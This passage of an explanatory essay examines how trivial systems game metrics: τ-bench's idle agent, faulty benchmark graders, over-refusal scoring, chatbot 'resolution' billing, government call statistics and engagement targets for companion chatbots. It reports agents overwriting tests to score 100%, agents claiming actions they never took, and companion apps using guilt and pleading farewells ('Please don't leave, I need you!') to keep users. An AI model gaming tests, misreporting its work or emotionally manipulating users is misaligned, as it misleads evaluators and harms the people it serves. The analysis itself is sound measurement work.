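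*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. The idle agent succeeds because the designers deliberately included requests that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, reads the rules, explains why it can't make the change, and leaves the database as it was. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too.

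The idle agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%). In τ-bench's other original setting, a shop, it passes only 6% because fewer of the requests are impossible. A further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks check only whether the agent's reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent that recites the entire database passes those too.

Zhu and colleagues use two kinds of validity to sort such faults:

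- Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to test.
- Outcome validity means that the benchmark records a success if and only if the agent succeeded at the task.

Failures of task validity and outcome validity correspond roughly to the two explanations for a tie between a trivial system and a real one, that the task didn't require reading the question or that the metric doesn't measure the intended outcome. The idle airline agent can count as either failure. If the task is just to leave a forbidden booking alone, the agent has done it without knowing the rules, so task validity fails. If the task includes telling the customer why, the agent has failed but the benchmark has recorded a success, so outcome validity fails. The second description seems better for a customer-service test, since a customer who gets no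 reply hasn't received any service.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns task validity and outcome validity into specific checks. One is whether the expected final state is complex enough that a trivial change, or none, is unlikely to match it. Another is whether there is evidence that an LLM judge agrees with people. Applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks revealed failures of task validity in seven, failures of outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in reporting in all ten. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, used an LLM judge that accepted an empty reply on tasks with no valid answer.

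The checklist also led to a repair of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws. The benchmark's checker had counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had not run. That fault alone had inflated performance by 32.5%.

An idle agent couldn't exploit some of the other faults. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything by overwriting the tests. Like the reply that deceives GPT-4, this is a deliberate exploit of the grader, and designers can prevent it by keeping the tests out of the agent's reach. That kind of fix doesn't work against the idle airline agent, because it doesn't tamper with anything.

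### What a τ-bench score shows above the floor

HAL, a Princeton project, kept a leaderboard for the original airline tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, before pausing it. The top two entries, built on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each scored 56%. Of the 26 entries, 13 scored below the idle agent's 38%. One of those 13 used GPT-5 and scored 30%, while another GPT-5 entry scored 48%, presumably with different software around the model.

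An agent that scores under 38% may still be more useful than one that does nothing. Like Finley in his forecasts, it attempts the hard cases and loses points for mistakes, such as changing a booking that it should have left alone.

The total also doesn't show which tasks an agent passed. An agent that scored 56% passed 28 of the 50 tasks, which could be all 19 impossible requests and only nine of the 31 possible ones (29%), or none of the impossible requests and 28 of the possible ones (90%). Separate scores for the two groups would show the difference. The idle agent would get 100% on the impossible requests and 0% on the possible ones.

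In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models in both settings. The table adds skill scores with the idle agent's scores as the floor, assuming it would also score 38% and 6% on the versions they used.

| Model | Airline score | Airline skill | Shop score | Shop skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 0.35 | 79% | 0.78 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 0.16 | 61% | 0.59 |
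| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 0.03 | 68% | 0.66 |

Mistral's model has a somewhat lower raw score with airline customers than with shoppers, but its skill score with airline customers is close to zero.

An agent that passes a task above the floor may still have handled it improperly. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 check the full transcripts for broken rules, invented facts, ignored requests and claims to have done things the agent hadn't done. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and setting, contained at least one violation. GPT-5, which was also one of the models under test, made most of these decisions, but the researchers examined 131 cases by hand. They also found some false alarms caused by the benchmark itself, including accidental successes produced by the simulated customer's odd behaviour.

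### What the revised versions changed

The original airline tasks contained errors that lowered scores as well. According to HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or answers that contradict the airline's rules. The best agent on that page scores 58.8%. HAL also publishes results for the 26 remaining tasks, and on *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* the agent at the top of the list scores 83.1%. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the logs of airline runs and concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated the best agents' reliability by nearly 50%. (Their measure of reliability was the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of five attempts.)

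Removing faulty tasks doesn't necessarily lower the score an idle agent can get. HAL's description of the smaller set, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists wrong answer keys, contradictions, vague descriptions and impossible dates as reasons for removing tasks. It doesn't mention removing tasks that an idle agent can pass, so somebody would have to run the idle agent again to find out how much of the 83.1% it could get.

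Sierra changed the grading in later versions. *τ²-Bench* (2025) has separate checks for the state of the database, the information the agent gave the customer, and the actions it took, along with plain-English statements of what should have happened. The idle agent would fail any task that checks whether the customer received an explanation.

Sierra released the next version, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. Its announcement describes corrections to the airline, shop and telecoms tasks that fix wrong expected actions, clear up ambiguities and tighten the grading. Many came from an audit by Amazon and some from Anthropic. By then, text agents that reason before answering scored about 85% on the customer-service tasks that Sierra also used to test voice agents. A new banking test was much harder. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents and then make the right changes to a database.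 The best model at release, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of tasks. That result would be meaningless if an idle agent could score 38%, but an idle agent should do badly wherever a task requires an update, such as freezing a card or opening a dispute.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to write the program that will grade a task, then tests the program on an attempt known to be wrong, such as the unchanged starting state that an idle agent would leave. If the program passes that attempt, the coding agent gets one chance to write a better one. Zhang and colleagues also instruct the coding agent to trust the database over the transcript, because the agent being graded can easily write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so.

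*Veritas* uses kappa to measure how well the finished graders agree with a benchmark's official verdicts. On τ²-bench, it scored 0.79, while seven ordinary coding agents with the same underlying model scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Some official verdicts are faulty, so the researchers first discarded those that accepted attempts known to be wrong.

### Systems that always refuse or always say "I don't know"

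A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a benchmark that counts only harmful answers. A forecaster who predicts a tornado every day would likewise get a perfect score if only missed tornadoes counted.

The remedy is to include harmless requests and count refusals of them as failures. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and a model refuses 95 of the harmful ones and five of the harmless ones. It answers 5% of the harmful requests, so on that measure alone it does worse than a model that always refuses, which answers none. Peirce's score subtracts the share of harmless requests refused from the share of harmful requests refused. The first model scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while a model that always refuses scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model that never refuses also scores zero.

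τ-bench makes a correction of this kind, though not a complete one. An airline agent that answers every customer with "I'm sorry, I can't do that" leaves the database unchanged. The benchmark's score is the share of all tasks that end in the right state, so this agent passes every impossible request, fails every possible one, and scores 38% instead of 100%. In the shop, where most requests are legitimate, it scores 6%. The mix of tasks therefore determines how much a refusal earns.

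Safety tests for agents also have to look beyond refusals because an agent can accept a reasonable task and still do damage by choosing a more powerful command than it needs. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reaches this conclusion after running them in realistic project folders and judging both their actions and the state in which they left the files.

Always saying "I don't know" exploits error rates in the same way, since a model that never answers makes no errors. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model with a rule that corrects for this, based on the grading form of SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. A correct answer scores 1, and anything else, including an abstention, scores 0. The paper notes that the rule still relies on an LLM judge, and that a weak judge may accept long wrong answers as correct.

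Under the 1-or-0 rule, a wrong guess scores no worse than a blank answer. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer changes that, as a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions illustrates.

| System | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Error rate | Average under 1 or 0 | Average with −1 for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 600 | 250 | 150 | 25% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| The same model when it always guesses | 640 | 360 | 0 | 36% | 0.64 | 0.28 |
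| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by error rate puts the system that never answers first. The 1-or-0 rule puts it last but rewards guessing over caution, and the penalty reverses that. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, answering raises a model's average score only when its chance of being right is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. The right penalty depends on what happens to unanswered questions. A company whose bot passes them to human staff would probably want a heavier penalty than a company whose customers have nobody else to ask.

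## Deflection and containment in customer service, from phone menus to AI agents

Before they had chatbots, companies tracked contained calls, which stay within an automated phone menu and never reach a live agent. A phone menu, or interactive voice response (IVR) system, plays recorded options and lets the caller choose by pressing keys or speaking. Speech Technology's *Improving the Customer Experience with IVR Analytics* gives automating calls as the main purpose of these systems. Connections Magazine advised companies that wanted to cut costs to measure how well a menu contained calls. According to the same article, many menus neither met callers' goals nor produced the expected savings, because companies adjusted them on gut feeling instead of data about what callers wanted.

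Peterson and Suhm (2005), in the patent *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit of an automated response*, measure the benefit of an automated system more carefully, as the agent time it saves. They record the sequence of events in many calls and calculate how long an agent would have needed for the tasks involved.

Suppose a thousand people phone a bank. The menu reads 200 of them their balance, which would have taken an agent 90 seconds each. Another 300 hang up without having done anything, and 500 reach an agent. Containment is 50%, and the menu has saved five hours of agents' time by handling the 200 balance requests. The bank then replaces the menu with a recording of its web address, and containment rises to 100%. The recording performs none of the callers' tasks, so it saves no time by that measure. The bank's wage bill might still fall because nobody reaches an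 agent, but that saving would come from leaving callers' requests unhandled, and a containment rate combines it with the savings from completed tasks.

Chatbot suppliers later began to charge by a count of this kind. Zendesk had charged for bots by monthly active users, an engagement metric, or by "Answer Bot resolutions". In August 2024 it introduced a price per "automated resolution", a request that a bot settles without a human agent. Under this pricing, a supplier's definition of "resolved" affects its income as well as the figures on a manager's dashboard.

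### What suppliers charge for

Intercom charges 99 cents for each "outcome" of its AI agent, Fin. One kind of outcome is a resolution. According to Fin's pricing page, a resolution is confirmed if the customer writes something like "OK thanks", and assumed if the customer stays silent for 24 hours after Fin's last answer. (Intercom used to call an assumed resolution a "soft resolution".) Under these rules, Intercom also bills an assumed resolution when a customer dislikes the answer and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human.

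If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge. It would presumably keep the money if the customer phoned the company instead. A reply from the company's staff doesn't cancel the charge if the customer hadn't asked for more help. On Intercom's forum, bosbeest asked in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* why staff would ever write to a customer in the same chat except to solve the issue. Intercom answered that it had wrongly told an event audience that such a reply would prevent the charge.

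If Fin asks the customer to clarify something and gets no reply, however, Intercom doesn't count a resolution or charge for one. Help Scout's *AI Resolutions Pricing* describes a similar rule. Help Scout charges 75 cents when the bot responds to the question and the customer doesn't ask for more help after its last response, but greetings and follow-up questions are free.

HubSpot has a stricter requirement for the bot's reply. Under its *Understand the customer agent*, the bot must share a source, such as a help article, or perform an action, such as a password reset. The conversation then counts as resolved unless the customer asks for a human or uses a trigger phrase the company has set within 72 hours of their last message. It still counts as resolved if staff take over on their own initiative. After 72 hours, neither negative feedback nor a request for a transfer changes the status.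 My AskAI's *HubSpot Breeze AI Pricing Explained* (2026), a competitor's blog post, gives the price as 50 cents.

Zendesk and Atlassian also use an LLM judge to assess conversations. Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has waited for 72 hours of silence before the judge assesses a conversation. If the judge approves it, Zendesk records a "verified resolution" and charges for it. Otherwise, Zendesk records a "contained resolution", which is free. To count a resolution, Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, no handover to a human and the LLM judge's approval. Atlassian's *About AI agent resolutions* set 3 December 2026 as the start date for charges.

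### What one fixed sentence would earn

The table shows how each supplier would bill for the help-pages bot, which sends everybody "Please see our help pages", in this case with a link to an article. Of a thousand customers, 50 find their answer and leave. Another 475 find nothing and leave without replying. Another 175 ask again, get the same sentence and give up. The remaining 300 ask for a person. The charges are calculated on the assumption that the supplier's software accepts the sentence as an answer, and they exclude monthly fees and free allowances.

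| Supplier | Paid conversations, help-pages bot | Payment | Payment for "Can you tell me more?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | 700 | $693 | nothing |
| Help Scout | 700 | $525 | nothing |
| HubSpot | 700 | $350 | nothing |
| Zendesk, since May 2026 | those the LLM judge passes, at most 525 | nothing if the judge rejects them all | nothing if the judge rejects them all |
| Atlassian | those the LLM judge passes | nothing if the judge rejects them all | nothing if the judge rejects them all |

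The 175 customers who asked twice count as resolved under Fin's and Help Scout's rules because both rules, read literally, depend on what happens after the bot's last answer. A bot that replies to every message always sends the last one, since the customer eventually stops writing. HubSpot would also count them as resolved because they never asked for a human.

With Fin, the company would pay $693 for 50 solved problems, or $13.86 each, because it would also be charged for 650 conversations that solved nothing. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution*, a piece of investor research, estimates that a resolution by a human costs roughly $10 to $15, so the company would save little or nothing.

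The reply "Can you tell me more?" gets no credit under the rules of Intercom, Help Scout or HubSpot, which exclude replies that only ask a question or share no source. These exclusions stop this trivial system but not the other one. A buyer would notice either bot within a day, so the rules matter more for a working bot that gives a vague general answer in one conversation out of ten. Those conversations would be hard to spot among the good ones.

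Intercom also charges for some conversations that reach a human. A company can write a "Procedure", a set of steps that ends with Fin passing the customer to staff, and each completed Procedure costs 99 cents. If a Procedure only passed customers on, a thousand of them would cost the company $990 with no deflection. Companies write their own Procedures, so they have no reason to do this, but the example shows that billable outcomes can greatly outnumber deflected contacts.

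Before May 2026, when software sorted a support ticket into a category and sent a prepared reply, Zendesk counted a resolution if neither the customer nor the client company's staff replied within 72 hours. The rule required no judge and no sign from the customer. Someone who waited three days to hear from a person therefore counted as helped, and the client company paid for more resolutions when its staff were slower to reply. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that Zendesk dropped the charge for these replies when it introduced the new categories.

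The same announcement changed the automated resolution rate that companies see on their dashboards:

- before 18 May 2026: verified ÷ all conversations
- after 18 May 2026: (contained + verified) ÷ all conversations

If the judge rejected all 525 of the help-pages bot's silent conversations, the old rate would be 0% and the new one up to 52.5%, with nothing to pay in either case. Zendesk warned its customers that their rate might rise. It still shows verified and contained resolutions separately, so readers can work out the stricter figure. It also recalculated up to two years of past data, which keeps a company's chart consistent over that period, but the chart may no longer match percentages the company published earlier.

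Zendesk criticises other suppliers for counting conversations as resolved when they end without solving anything. In its example, a customer asks about the status of a refund, the bot replies that refunds take five to seven business days, and the conversation ends. Zendesk wouldn't charge for this conversation if its judge rejected it, but it could now count as a contained resolution and raise the automated resolution rate.

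An LLM judge is probably still the best of these safeguards, even though some judges accept empty replies and a transcript doesn't include what happens after the chat.

### The case for deflection

Deflection is a reasonable measure of cost. Sacra puts an AI resolution at about $0.99 to $1.50, and the gap between that and the cost of a human is wide enough to survive a lot of failures. Suppose a bot closes a conversation for 99 cents, and a share *r* of its customers then phone a human at $10 each. Compared with sending everybody to a human, the company saves

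10 − 0.99 − 10*r* dollars per conversation

This stays positive until *r* reaches 0.90. A company could save money with a bot that fails most of its customers, and it would save more if those customers gave up than if they phoned. The financial case for deflection is therefore strong.

Customers also benefit when a machine can do the job quickly. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) that callers to the US pensions and benefits agency spent an average of 2.6 minutes in its automated phone system between May and September 2025. Over the full year, people who asked for a callback from an employee waited an average of 109 minutes. A caller who only wanted a replacement Medicare card was surely better off using the automated system.

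Keeping simple questions away from staff can also help people with harder ones. The US tax agency, the IRS, used to set high targets for answering its main phone lines, which are staffed by the same employees who handle letters. Bramwell (2026), in *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*, reports that these targets left employees idle for more than a million hours a year, waiting for calls while letters piled up. When the IRS lowered the targets, the effect on phone service was modest and many people with paper cases benefited.

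Reaching a human doesn't guarantee good service either. Treasury auditors listened to 200 recorded calls made to two IRS phone lines in early 2025, and Journal of Accountancy reports that 52 of the callers (26%) did not receive quality service. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 20% and 32%, so a bot that failed one customer in four might be no worse than the staff it replaced.

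Some customers who go silent have got the help they needed, as with good abandonment in search. The more of these customers there are, the better deflection works as a measure of success. Auditors have examined two US agencies that each receive tens of millions of calls a year, and neither had a reliable way to find out how many such customers it had.

### Social Security's automated calls

The Social Security Administration (SSA) received about 94 million calls to its national number in the year to September 2025.

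| What happened | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled the call | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee handled it | 33 million | 35% |
| The caller gave up, missed the callback or never got one | 23 million | 25% |
| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | 3% |

SSA adds the first two rows together and reports 68 million callers "served", a rise of 65% on the previous year.

The automated row excludes people who hung up before giving a response or completing a task, so SSA's count is stricter than a plain containment rate. But it doesn't require callers to have got what they wanted. The auditors mention callers who choose to hear about replacing a card or the location of a field office. Somebody who phoned about a missing payment, heard an office address and hung up would apparently count as served, so a system that gave every caller that address could be counted as serving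 millions of people.

The whole of the 65% rise came from automation. It handled about 300,000 calls a month in the earlier year, or 3.6 million in total, and nearly 35 million in the later one. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 37 million callers served by employees in the first year and 33 million in the second. (The auditors did not check the earlier year's figures, which came from a different phone system.)

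The increase in automated calls may be overstated. Until April 2025, SSA counted each response from the automated system, so one call about two things could count as two. Automated calls averaged 2.9 million a month over the year, but AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports 1.6 million for September 2025, after SSA corrected the count. A change in benefits law caused a surge of calls early in the year, which explains some of the difference.

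SSA does measure resolution, but only for people who speak to an employee. Of those who answered a survey after the call, 87% said their issue was resolved on first contact. People who dealt only with the automated system don't get the survey, and SSA collects their views through a web form that covers all its services. Assuming the 87% applies to everyone who spoke to an employee, the share of "served" callers whose problem was solved could be anywhere from 42%, if automation solved none of the problems it handled, to 94%, if it solved all of them. KFF Health News describes angry reviews of the phone bot on the agency's Facebook page, but these can't narrow the range because people choose whether to post.

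The agency's headline figure for waiting has a different fault. Its "average speed of answer" for the year was about 15 minutes, and SSA counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited for zero minutes. In all, 23.8 million callers got a callback, while 9.3 million stayed on hold until an employee answered. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) gives an average of 59 minutes for those who stayed on hold. Counting everyone's actual wait for an employee, the average is

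(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) ÷ 33.1 = 95 minutes

A trivial phone line that immediately offered every caller a callback could achieve an average speed of answer of zero, however late it called them back, because the average excludes time spent waiting for a callback. The Social Security Administration cancels any callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day, and its average also excludes the time those people spent waiting.

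*Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) announced that the auditors had recalculated the published figures from SSA's own data and found them accurate. "Accurate" here means that SSA had applied its definitions correctly. But SSA's strategic plan treats a lower average speed of answer as an improvement in customer experience, and recalculating the number can't show whether that is right. In July 2025 the agency removed most other phone measures from its website, including live waiting times, but kept the average speed of answer, the number and share of automated calls, the total served, and the share of calls answered within given times.

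Other figures in the audit do support SSA's claim that service improved.

| Measure | October 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait on hold, callbacks excluded | 51 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Calls abandoned in the queue or never returned | 1.6 million | 911,000 |

These improvements don't depend on counting callbacks as zero. They are the best outcome evidence for automation in any of these cases, but it is hard to say how much automation contributed. In July 2025, SSA began moving about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phones, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. From October to June, the number of phone staff had fallen by 13% while the average speed of answer hardly changed, which is consistent with automation having taken over some of their work. But the average wait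 on hold had risen to 64.5 minutes by June. The auditors did not examine whether moving field-office staff to the phones hurt service at the field offices.

*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the agency's figures for the following year, with an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes and 40% of calls attributed to call routing and voice recognition. Neither figure measures whether the people in that 40% got what they needed.

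### The tax service's "level of service"

The IRS's main phone measure, "level of service," is the percentage of callers who reach an employee on one group of phone lines, known as Accounts Management. It excludes calls that go to an automated response rather than counting them as successes. It also excludes calls to other lines and callers who hang up before they join a queue.

Automation can raise the IRS's level of service without employees answering any more calls. Suppose 500 people are waiting for an employee and 250 get through, for a level of service of 50%. If the IRS diverts 200 of the others to a recording, employees still answer 250 calls, but the level of service rises to 250 ÷ 300, or 83%.

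Bramwell's figures for the 2026 filing season show how much the exclusions matter. The level of service was 73%, but the IRS received 48.1 million calls across all its lines, and employees answered 9.9 million of them (21%), down from 25% the year before. Recordings may have helped some of the other 79%, since they can settle many simple questions, but the IRS can't conclude that they did.

Some of the unanswered callers clearly needed more than a recording. About 2.4 million calls went to a line for people who had to prove their identity before the IRS would release refunds it had frozen on suspicion of identity theft. Employees answered 19% of those calls. On the line for people who couldn't pay their tax bill in full, they answered 31%, after an average wait of 45 minutes.

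The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), which represents taxpayers within the IRS, criticised the level of service measure because it doesn't show whether the IRS resolved the caller's issue. It also recommended that by the end of the 2026 financial year the IRS adopt a measure for its chatbots and voice bots that includes whether issues were resolved.

Auditors found a similar gap in the IRS's text chats. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, or TIGTA (2026), reported that the IRS had expanded the chat tools in its debt collection service without adequately checking whether they worked, and that its performance data were unreliable. According to FedScoop, the auditors thought the live chats provided a good service, though some of the statistical reports didn't add up. TIGTA pointed out that bad information in a chat could lead someone to file an inaccurate tax return. That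 person might leave the chat satisfied and discover the mistake months later, too late for a rule based on 24 or 72 hours of silence to count it.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank claimed the bot had reduced call numbers. The Market Online's *'Not redundant': CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) puts the expected reduction at 2,000 calls a week.

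The union's members, however, reported that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised to the staff. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank conceded workloads had increased.

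The published numbers don't fit together well even if the bot worked as expected. If the 45 employees each worked a 38-hour week, they would provide 1,710 hours. Eliminating 2,000 calls would free that much time only if each call took about 51 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, but the expected drop in calls doesn't seem large enough to justify them.

The rise in calls doesn't prove that the bot failed, because calls might have risen even more without it. To work out how many staff it needs, a bank has to count the calls that still reach them, because the bot's log can overstate how many calls were saved. If a bot contains 2,000 calls and 1,500 of those callers phone again and reach a human, the log shows 2,000 calls saved, but staff have only 500 fewer to answer.

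Information Age also notes that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, rehired some of its customer service staff after replacing them with chatbots, which suggests it had misjudged how many people it needed. Without figures for resolution or repeat contacts, we can't tell how many customers the chatbots failed.

### Reaching a human

Regulators have paid most attention to customers who can't get past the automated system. In June 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, which describes bank customers stuck in "doom loops", where a chatbot keeps giving unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a person. The bureau relied partly on complaints, which show that this happens but not how often. It warned that banks could break existing consumer law if, for instance, a chatbot failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a charge. The report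 did not give customers a right to speak to a human.

The European Union has created a right of that kind for financial services sold at a distance, such as a loan taken out online. Under Directive 2023/2673, consumers can request and obtain human intervention when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before the contract is concluded and, in justified cases, afterward. Member states must apply these rules from 19 June 2026. The directive doesn't cover a broadband company's support line or a tax office.

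A guaranteed route to a human would help customers who know to ask for one, but it wouldn't make deflection a valid measure of how much a bot helps. If the help-pages bot had to put through the 300 customers who asked for a person, its deflection rate would fall from 100% to 70%. It would then have the same rate as the useful bot, which solves ten times as many problems.

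## Engagement as a target for chatbots and AI assistants, 2014 to 2026

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old girl, in China in May 2014. The company designed it as a companion, so most conversations had no problem to solve and a resolution rate did not apply. Zhou, Gao and colleagues explain in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) that they aimed to raise conversation-turns per session (CPS), because they considered a chatbot with a higher CPS more engaging.

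| Generation | Launch | CPS | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2nd | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| 3rd | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| 4th | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| 5th | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| 6th | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session, which Zhou and colleagues call substantially better than human conversation. Conversations between people averaged nine turns in Microsoft's own user study, and digital assistants of the time averaged one to three. An earlier paper, *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), cites XiaoIce's long sessions as demonstrating its value to users. The longest, in China, lasted 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours, or about one turn every 15 seconds. Microsoft also limited sessions to 30 minutes to protect users' health, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer conversations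 are better.

### Bland replies and long averages

Zhou and colleagues knew that a nearly trivial system could raise CPS. They note that a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can sometimes prolong a conversation, much as ELIZA's and Lenny's stock lines did. They therefore averaged CPS over millions of users and a period of one to six months. They argue that few people want to talk again to a bot that gives such replies, so over a long period both CPS and the number of active users would fall.

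The long average helps less than this suggests, because a user who never comes back adds no more turns or sessions to it. Suppose a thousand people try the earlier "Can you tell me more?" bot and average eight turns each. Nine hundred never return, and the other hundred each have ten more sessions of eight turns. After six months the bot's CPS is still eight, twice that of the ordinary assistant. It would fall only if the people who returned wrote less each time. Losing users does lower the second measure, the number of active users. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) compares the two measures to ones used in search, where turns per session indicate short-term engagement and sessions per user, Bing's preferred metric, indicate long-term engagement.

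When XiaoIce could not find a valid response, it might give a stock reply such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" Its designers considered this better than "I don't know" because it kept the conversation going. They also trained the model that chose XiaoIce's replies on examples labelled 0, 1 or 2, partly according to whether a reply was likely to end the conversation or drive it forward. For a user with a stomach ache, asking about drinking hot water was labelled 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" was labelled 2. A friend might say the same, but these labels would teach the model to prefer replies that keep the user chatting.

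The designers accepted shorter sessions to make XiaoIce more useful. They added skills such as weather reports and control of household devices, which lower CPS because they finish a task quickly, and argued that these skills would bring people back. From 2016 to 2018, CPS stayed at 23 while the number of active users more than quadrupled. This is consistent with their argument, but XiaoIce also launched in India and Indonesia during those years, so the growth can't be attributed to the skills alone.

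Records from Zo, Microsoft's English-language chatbot, suggest that long sessions and frequent visits can conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. Different kinds of people may use a chatbot differently, so these records can't show whether making sessions longer makes users less likely to return.

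### Chai's experiments with conversation length and retention

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, ran experiments that bear on this question. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, assumed that people who find a bot's replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. They built a system to find such replies:

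1. The chatbot, based on the open model GPT-J, writes four possible replies to each message.
2. A smaller "reward model" scores each of them.
3. The app sends the user the reply with the highest score.

Irvine and colleagues trained the reward model on logged conversations, so they did not have to pay people to rate replies. They trained three versions. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, one whether the user would accept a reply without pressing "retry", and one whether both would happen. They then tested the chatbot with each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of the same chatbot without a reward model.

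| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user doesn't press "retry" | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

(The changes are relative. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a rise of 30.3% makes that 13%.)

A team choosing among the three versions by conversation length would have picked the first, which raised retention least. The second barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. The 12.6-point gap between the two is about twice its margin of error, so it is probably real. Pressing "retry" is a small complaint about one reply, and avoiding such complaints seems to have brought back more users than lengthening conversations did.

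User ratings did little to help Chai lengthen conversations. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to favor four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error.

Conversation length also depended on factors other than the content of the replies. Conversations were 3% shorter when Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay and 6% shorter when they added a two-second delay. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 324,029 conversations on a site where visitors compare AI models. Slower first answers led to fewer second questions but made almost no difference to whether visitors came back within seven days. Return visits may therefore be less sensitive than conversation length to such factors.

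Chai treated engagement and entertainment as the purpose of its app. If people use a chatbot for fun, returning to it is a fairly direct sign that they get what they want, much as a long call was for Lenny's users. But Irvine and colleagues did not ask whether the people who kept using the app were glad they did.

### Fixed replies to a goodbye

Users of companion apps sometimes say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a last chance to keep them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with an app's chatbot, and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and sorted the replies by hand.

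In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to delay the user's exit. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support well-being, never did this.

The researchers then measured whether such replies work. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then send a farewell. Jessie's answer depended only on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned the person:

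- The control group got a friendly goodbye.
- "Premature exit" protested that the user was going just as the two were getting acquainted.
- "Emotional neglect" was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"
- "Pressure to respond" complained that the user was leaving without answering.
- "Fear of missing out" was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."
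- "Restraint" described Jessie grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go.

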